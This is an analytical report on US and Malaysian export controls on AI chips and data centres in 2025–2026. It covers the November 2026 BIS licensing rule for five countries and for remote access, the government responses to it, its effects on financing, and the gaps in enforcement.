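Since June 2022, the authorities have also been able to let people who unintentionally commit certain offences pay a sum instead of facing prosecution. These offences include breaches of section 12, according to a presentation published by Singapore Customs (2022).

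### The trade agreement with Washington

Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It mainly covers tariffs and market access, but it also commits Malaysia to cooperate with the United States on export controls. This cooperation could range from sharing shipping records to copying American restrictions into Malaysian law. The agreement does not by itself create an offence for a Malaysian exporter, because Malaysian courts apply a treaty only once domestic law gives effect to it.

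The status of Malaysia's trade agreement with the US has been uncertain since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law used to impose the tariffs did not authorise them. The agreement was meant to reduce those tariffs, so the ruling removed much of what Malaysia had been promised in return for its commitments.

The agreement doesn't seem to have changed Malaysia's basic policy. More than a year after the signing, MITI still said it did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account. When new US restrictions arrived in November 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked American officials to explain them. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he promised to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved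 data-centre projects once Washington communicated them officially. This would be a form of cooperation, but it would leave enforcement to the United States.

### A law to monitor data centres

On 12 November 2026 Johari said Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Caixin's *马来西亚拟立法加强数据中心监管 防止先进AI芯片转出口* (2026) describes the law's purpose as preventing the re-export of advanced chips. Such a law could cover machines already in the country, and perhaps the tenants who use them, neither of which the permit rule covers.

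One proposed method compares a data centre's electricity use with the chips it is supposed to contain. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that real power use varies and that a lack of physical audits could undermine the plan.

A data centre with 1,000 eight-chip servers, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, would draw 11.2 megawatts at full load. If the owner secretly removed 100 servers, the rest would draw about 10.1 megawatts at full load, the same as all 1,000 running at roughly 90% of full power. An inspector looking only at the meter couldn't distinguish the removal from a drop in use. The removal of most of the servers would be easier to detect, unless the owner replaced them with ordinary machines that used as much electricity.

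The method also can't check servers that are supposedly in storage, since they use no power, so someone would have to open the boxes. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors thousands of replicas that were supposedly servers in storage.

Tom's Hardware reports that the planned law would also make operators pay for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. This could discourage a front company from claiming a large data centre just to justify a server order, because it would have to pay for the electricity capacity it reserved.

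It is unclear whether this is the same law the economy ministry announced a month earlier. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reported on 19 October that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill would go to the cabinet in 2027. The ministry said the bill would address energy, water and benefits to the local economy, and did not mention chip smuggling. The government could add chip monitoring to that bill or draft a separate one, but a bill that reaches the cabinet in 2027 must still pass parliament before inspectors can use it.

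## US licensing for Southeast Asia, from the 2025 draft to the November 2026 rule

The United States took nearly two years to settle on a licence requirement for chips entering Malaysia, whose own permit rule applies to chips leaving the country. The Biden administration wrote a requirement in January 2025 that was never enforced, and the Trump administration drafted a narrower one that July but didn't issue it. In November 2026, the Trump administration required licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same rule restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

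### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026). Buyers in the first tier needed no licence, those in the second needed one but could expect approval, and those in the third, which included China, could expect refusal. The favoured destinations listed by JD Supra, a website that republishes law firms' notes, are mostly in Europe but also include Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Neither Singapore nor any other Southeast Asian country was on the list.

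Once a middle-tier country's total passed its allocation, BIS would review further applications under a policy of denial, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Each country's allocation was 790 million TPP through the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Taiwan shipped the equivalent of 91,000 chips to Malaysia in April 2025 alone, by the import estimate used earlier. Even if only half of those goods were AI hardware, that month's shipments would have used about 90% of the three-year allocation.

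The rule also had exceptions to the quota. American cloud companies could apply for a separate authorisation, and any buyer without a Chinese headquarters or parent could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The quota would therefore have mainly restricted large orders by non-American companies, such as the 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned to install in Malaysia for ByteDance.

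The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled both chips and the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models.

American chip makers disliked nearly all of this. Their trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the government had prepared the rule "without formal industry consultation" and called it poorly calibrated. Allied governments protested too, according to Morrison Foerster. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, though it had not settled the terms of the replacement.

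As a result, a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent faced no licence requirement in practice. Baker McKenzie concluded that Chinese-owned buyers were again subject to the older headquarters requirement, but BIS took a year to confirm this.

### The July 2025 draft for Malaysia and Thailand

In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand to stop chips from reaching China through the two countries. This was the first sign of a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, which the draft would also have formally rescinded.

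According to Bloomberg, the draft would have let companies headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for a few months after publication. Other exemptions would have protected supply chains, because chip companies send a lot of work, such as packaging, to factories in both countries.

Leaving out Singapore was an odd choice if the aim was to stop diversion. Prosecutors there had charged three men over servers sent to Malaysia, and suppliers could have kept selling servers to Singapore companies without a licence. Sending the servers on to Malaysia would presumably have needed one, since US rules cover re-exports.

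Washington never issued the draft and appears never to have explained why. Three possible explanations fit the dates, and none has better evidence than the others. Malaysia announced its permit rule ten days after Bloomberg's report, which gave American officials a reason to wait. Both countries were also negotiating over tariffs with the United States, and Malaysia's trade agreement that October included a promise to cooperate on export controls. Finally, Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a truce with Beijing, so it may have been reluctant to add new chip restrictions.

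### The licence for five countries

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had been expecting some of its provisions.

Its authorship was unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release, credits two other bodies with writing the rule and ordering its release: the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. (The press release and the rule also say "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules said "artificial intelligence", because an executive order now requires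 it.)

Under the destination requirement, anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip or server to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil needs a licence, and so does anyone who transfers one within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the risk of diversion as its reason but does not estimate how many chips have been diverted through each country.

The rule changes the legal position of most of the transactions described in earlier sections. A Singapore company with no Chinese parent could previously buy servers for a data hall in Johor without a US licence. Now the supplier needs a licence for the delivery, and the Johor company needs another if it later sells the machines to a neighbour. The country on the invoice makes no difference. If a Singapore company pays for servers that fly straight from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur, the supplier needs a licence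 for Malaysia.

BIS deliberately left a large gap in the five-country requirement, which doesn't apply when the company receiving or using the chips is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent there. In return, whoever ships or transfers the chips must report to BIS, monthly according to Stan. The exclusion depends on the buyer's headquarters, so a California server maker selling to a Malaysian company doesn't benefit from it.

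In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) expects a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can expand freely in Singapore while local and other foreign operators wait for licences. The July 2025 draft was more generous to other countries, at least for a few months, but a Japanese or Australian cloud company in Johor now needs a licence.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept its exception for manufacturing. Companies that assemble servers in Johor for export can presumably keep receiving chips and boards under that exception if they meet its conditions. Without it, the new rule would have interrupted production of servers for American data centres.

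A less noticed provision affects chip designers. Foundries and packaging firms must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless somebody shows otherwise. The rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence, a group that now includes Singapore and Malaysia. A Malaysian start-up that designs an advanced processor for non-AI uses may find it harder to get it manufactured.

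### Adding countries and punishing them

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Philippines, for example, is not among the five listed countries and was not on the older list that covers Vietnam, so a Philippine company with no Chinese parent can still buy AI servers without a licence. A trader looking for a new transshipment route could use that gap. The power to add countries lets Washington respond to such a shift, but only after seeing it happen.

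The rule also addresses governments. Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and names several things it might do to them:

- restrict imports from the country
- add licence requirements for advanced chips
- lower the country's standing in the US export-control system
- put foreign companies or people involved on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them

The rule's summary doesn't define what counts as tolerating evasion. Singapore investigates breaches of its own laws and leaves breaches of American law to the United States. Most governments would consider this normal, though an impatient official in Washington might call it tolerance. The vagueness may make the threat more effective, since a government that doesn't know what is required will tend to do more than it must. But it also means a cooperative government can't know whether it has done enough.

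### The worldwide control on data centres

The second control concerns how a data centre uses its chips, wherever the data centre is. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give certain companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

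"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. Dividing that total by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips a Chinese customer can rent before the control applies. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia rates the newer B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 36,000 (4,500 × 8).

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers | Power |
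|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 | About 1.1 MW |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 | About 0.7 MW |

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per B200. With either chip, the threshold is about one megawatt. The industry estimates that roughly 700 MW in the country serves Chinese customers. Not all of that is AI computing, but any sizable tenant that trains models will exceed the threshold. The 300 servers that the engineers from Beijing rented in 2025 would be at about three times the threshold if they held H100s, and ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s would be at 108 times the threshold.

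The threshold is small but still allows serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. A Chinese company renting 759 H100s, one short of the limit, would use that many chip-hours in about five months. The control limits how fast a tenant can compute, but not how much it computes in total. The largest models of 2026 take far more computing than V3 did and would need years on the same number of chips, so the threshold constrains the leading Chinese laboratories much more than the smaller ones.

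It is less clear whether operators should count each customer separately or add them together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same operator, none is near the threshold, but together they are well past it. Until BIS clarifies this, a careful operator would count them together.

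Operators with several sites also have to count across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Five buildings with 90 servers each, connected by fibre and working together in this way, therefore count as one data center rather than five. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

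### Knowledge, later changes and the 90-day deadline

The supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use when it ships, in the same broad sense as under the headquarters test. BIS also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China. This inquiry is wider than the headquarters test. A company 20% owned by Chinese shareholders may pass the test, but its supplier should still find out about that stake and ask who controls the company.

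The control also applies after delivery. If a Malaysian operator buys servers for local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI laboratory, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the servers haven't moved. The operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, therefore needs a licence before the new tenant exceeds the threshold.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that selects which products an online shop displays or which video plays next. BIS said these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance and online retailers, which run such systems for users across Southeast Asia. It applies only to the data-centre control, so a Malaysian operator that wants new chips for a recommender still needs the ordinary licence for Malaysia.

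Data centres that already had large Chinese customers before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An operator that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". That wording is milder than one might expect, because it puts the operator's future orders at risk without plainly calling the existing service a violation. BIS may have chosen it because these arrangements did not change on publication day, which makes it hard to identify a new transfer that needed a licence.

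The 90 days apply only to those existing services. The five-country licence has applied since 19 November, although Garekar says the whole rule starts after 90 days. Shipments already on their way had a separate, conditional 30-day grace period.

### Three buyers in Johor

The two controls are easy to confuse because they overlap in Malaysia. The table shows how they would apply to three hypothetical orders of B200s for data halls in Johor.

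| Buyer | Licence for shipping to Malaysia? | Licence under the data-centre control? |
|---|---|---|
| A US cloud company ordering 4,000 chips | No, but the shipper must report | Only if Chinese customers get more than 333 chips |
| A Malaysian operator ordering 400 chips for local customers | Yes | No |
| A Malaysian operator ordering 2,400 chips, all for one Chinese AI company | Yes | Yes |

The American company gets its servers quickly, but the second control applies to it too. A cloud company could easily rent a tenth of such a cluster, 400 chips with a combined TPP of 14.4 million, to Chinese customers. The supplier would need a licence if it knew of the plan. If the customers arrived later, the cloud company would need one itself. To stay below the threshold, it has to know the ultimate parent of every customer, including those who sign up online with a credit card and a Singapore address.

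The second buyer has done nothing to attract suspicion and has the clearest grounds for complaint. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, it could have bought its 400 chips, which total 14.4 million TPP, without a licence. That exception appears to have ended with the rest of the rule. The buyer now needs a licence even for a single server and has to wait for it, while an American competitor nearby does not. BIS could reply that the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case also looked like an ordinary local buyer.

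The third buyer needs a licence on both grounds, and its chips total seven times the threshold. Its best argument for a licence would be that the tenant would use them for something harmless. If the tenant ran only a recommender system, the data-centre control would no longer apply, but the operator would still have to persuade BIS on the first ground. If the contract transferred the servers to the tenant, the headquarters test, which has no minimum size, would also apply.

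Under the old rules, a dishonest buyer had to satisfy only a supplier that wanted the sale. A Singapore or Bangkok company that wants several thousand servers, as in the criminal cases, must now also get approval from a government official, who can ask where it will put them. The company can still lie, as buyers in those cases allegedly lied to Dell or Super Micro, but a false statement in a licence application is a federal offence, and BIS learns of the order before the servers leave.

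### What the governments said

Within hours of the announcement, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and asking US authorities about "trusted access for Singapore companies", Garekar reports. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, used the same expression the next day, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). The ministries didn't define the term, which could mean faster licences for companies that Singapore vouches for, or an exclusion like the American one. Singapore would have to offer something in return, most obviously information about who uses the chips.

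Thailand came closest to welcoming the rule. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the government had been prepared for it. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," she said, and promised closer scrutiny of companies and data centres, as Ang reports. Thailand has not yet announced charges over the Bangkok company in Bloomberg's report on the Super Micro case.

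Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its data-centre industry about the likely effects, Ang adds.

Malaysia told its data centres to comply, and in the case of Megaspeed it asked for somewhat more than the US blacklisting required. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's trade ministry instructed its investment agency to notify operators that they should not host these companies, lease them space or provide them with services, Mustaffa reports. The US listing restricts the supply of US-controlled goods, and renting out floor space is not obviously a supply of goods. Malaysia says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls, and it can still say so because the notice is advice, not a law.

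China's commerce ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures over the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's earlier order reversing Meta's purchase of Manus shows that Beijing can act on such warnings. A Southeast Asian operator that expels a Chinese tenant to satisfy Washington may therefore also have to worry about Beijing's reaction.

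### The effect on data-centre financing

Malaysian banks had put about half of their pending data-centre loans on hold by November. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that financiers were still in the market but had become choosier. He thought projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers, or can't show how they would comply with US rules, could have trouble finding funds.

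Lenders have reason to wait until BIS has decided some licence applications, because until then they can't estimate how likely a refusal is. Suppose a bank finances a building whose main tenant is a Chinese AI company. If BIS refuses the licence, the tenant has no machines to put there and stops paying rent, and the bank is left with a half-empty building designed for equipment its owner can't buy. A long delay could do nearly as much harm, because interest on the loan continues in the meantime.

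The former project manager who thought that up to half of the region's signed capacity "may not happen" said operators reserve large amounts of electricity, about half of it for Chinese clients, to fix the price before demand arrives. The expected profit can exceed the penalty for not using the power. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, nearly 17 times the capacity operating in November. Much of that demand was speculative before any rule appeared, so not every cancelled reservation is for a data centre that would otherwise have been built.

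Malaysia's approvals of data-centre investment had also slowed before the November rule. They totalled RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 and RM123.5 billion in the first nine months, which leaves RM27.7 billion for the third quarter, about 40% below the average of the previous two quarters. The nine-month figure includes cloud computing, so if the half-year figure doesn't, the real fall was larger. A few very large projects can move a quarterly total, so one quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Even so, the earlier slowdown is a reason not to attribute a weak end to the year entirely to the rule.

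Projects with American tenants could gain. If Microsoft or Google can get chips without a licence and a local cloud company can't, developers take the least risk by building for the American companies. US companies were already Malaysia's largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved investment across all industries, compared with about RM38 billion from China. Mustaffa's industry sources expected data centres with established clients and a wider range of services to suffer less.

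Operators outside that group were cautious. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, said the day after the announcement that "it's still an interim rule". BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the terms. The licensing deadline for operators with Chinese customers falls less than a month later.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS had told companies since 2009 that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule narrows this position considerably without entirely overturning it.

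The rule avoids a direct contradiction by regulating the chips. Exporting, re-exporting or transferring the hardware requires a licence when the parties know how a data centre will use it. BIS has long restricted goods by end use, for example when a buyer wants an ordinary pump for a missile programme, and it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". On this argument, a rental contract is only evidence of what the hardware is for.

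That works well for new shipments, but less well for servers that have been in Johor since 2024, when only the customer using them changes. BIS has to treat the new customer as a change of end use, even though the servers do the same kind of calculation as before. An operator could argue that the end use has always been rental and so has not changed.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export-control law. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, calls the majority overwhelming. A challenger could also argue, then, that the House would not have seen a need for a new law if BIS already had this power. The usual reply is that legislators often spell out an existing power to remove doubt, and that a vote in one chamber is weak evidence of what an older law means.

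The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion has good reason to object, because those assertions could support an enforcement case against it. BIS would probably reply that the opinion doesn't cover a contract giving the tenant control of the machines, an argument that might also apply to the Beijing engineers' 300 servers.

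The chip makers' earlier complaint about lack of consultation also applies to this rule, which took effect on the day it was published. But the US export-control statute exempts BIS from the normal duty to consult the public before making a rule, and rules out most of the usual grounds for suing an agency. A company that sued would have to argue that BIS went beyond the statute or violated the constitution. Most companies will prefer to submit a comment, because they would otherwise be suing the office that decides their licence applications.

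### Who would notice a violation?

The five-country licence is the easier half to enforce, because exporters, freight companies and server makers handle the goods, and many of them have American staff or assets they could lose. The weak point may be the exclusion for US-headquartered companies. "Headquartered" is still undefined, so a front company might qualify by renting an office in Delaware or California, which is as easy as renting one in Singapore. The required reports give BIS the name of each such buyer, which should help if BIS staff read them.

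The data-centre control depends on facts that a physical inspection cannot establish. An inspector in a Johor data hall would find the same servers whether the user was a Malaysian bank or a laboratory in Hangzhou. To identify the user, BIS needs contracts, payment records and network logs, which a Malaysian operator has no general duty under Malaysian law to give to an American agency.

Another weakness is that buyers can split their orders. A Chinese company could rent 90 H100 servers from each of five unrelated operators, through five subsidiaries, and stay under the threshold at every site. It couldn't easily train one very large model this way, because the chips have to exchange data quickly, but it could still run experiments, train smaller models and serve customers. BIS may consider that acceptable, since its stated worry is training and running advanced models, though running a finished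 model for many users is easy to split across sites.

The recommender exception has a similar problem, because recommendation systems run on the same chips as language models and a tenant can switch from one to the other overnight. Cautious operators could write the permitted use into the contract and monitor power consumption and network traffic, which show different patterns during a long training run. A tenant such as ByteDance probably would not accept that monitoring.

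BIS has one strong means of pressure on data centre operators, who need a continuous supply of parts and new chips. An operator that loses access to American hardware can keep its current machines running for a few years but then falls behind its competitors. For a company that plans to grow, the threat of future restrictions could matter more than a fine. The threat matters much less to a company that plans to fill a single order for a Chinese customer and then close, and the criminal cases suggest that such buyers are a large part of the problem.

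Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly shifted their budgets towards Chinese chips, which suggests that they take the rule seriously. This shift is a better sign of compliance than anything the operators have said, but it is in tension with the other aim in BIS's press release, to promote American technology around the world.

Congress may add more restrictions. Wen reports that in mid-November lawmakers were trying to put several export-control measures into the annual defence bill. They were still weighing stricter chip controls on 3 December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026).
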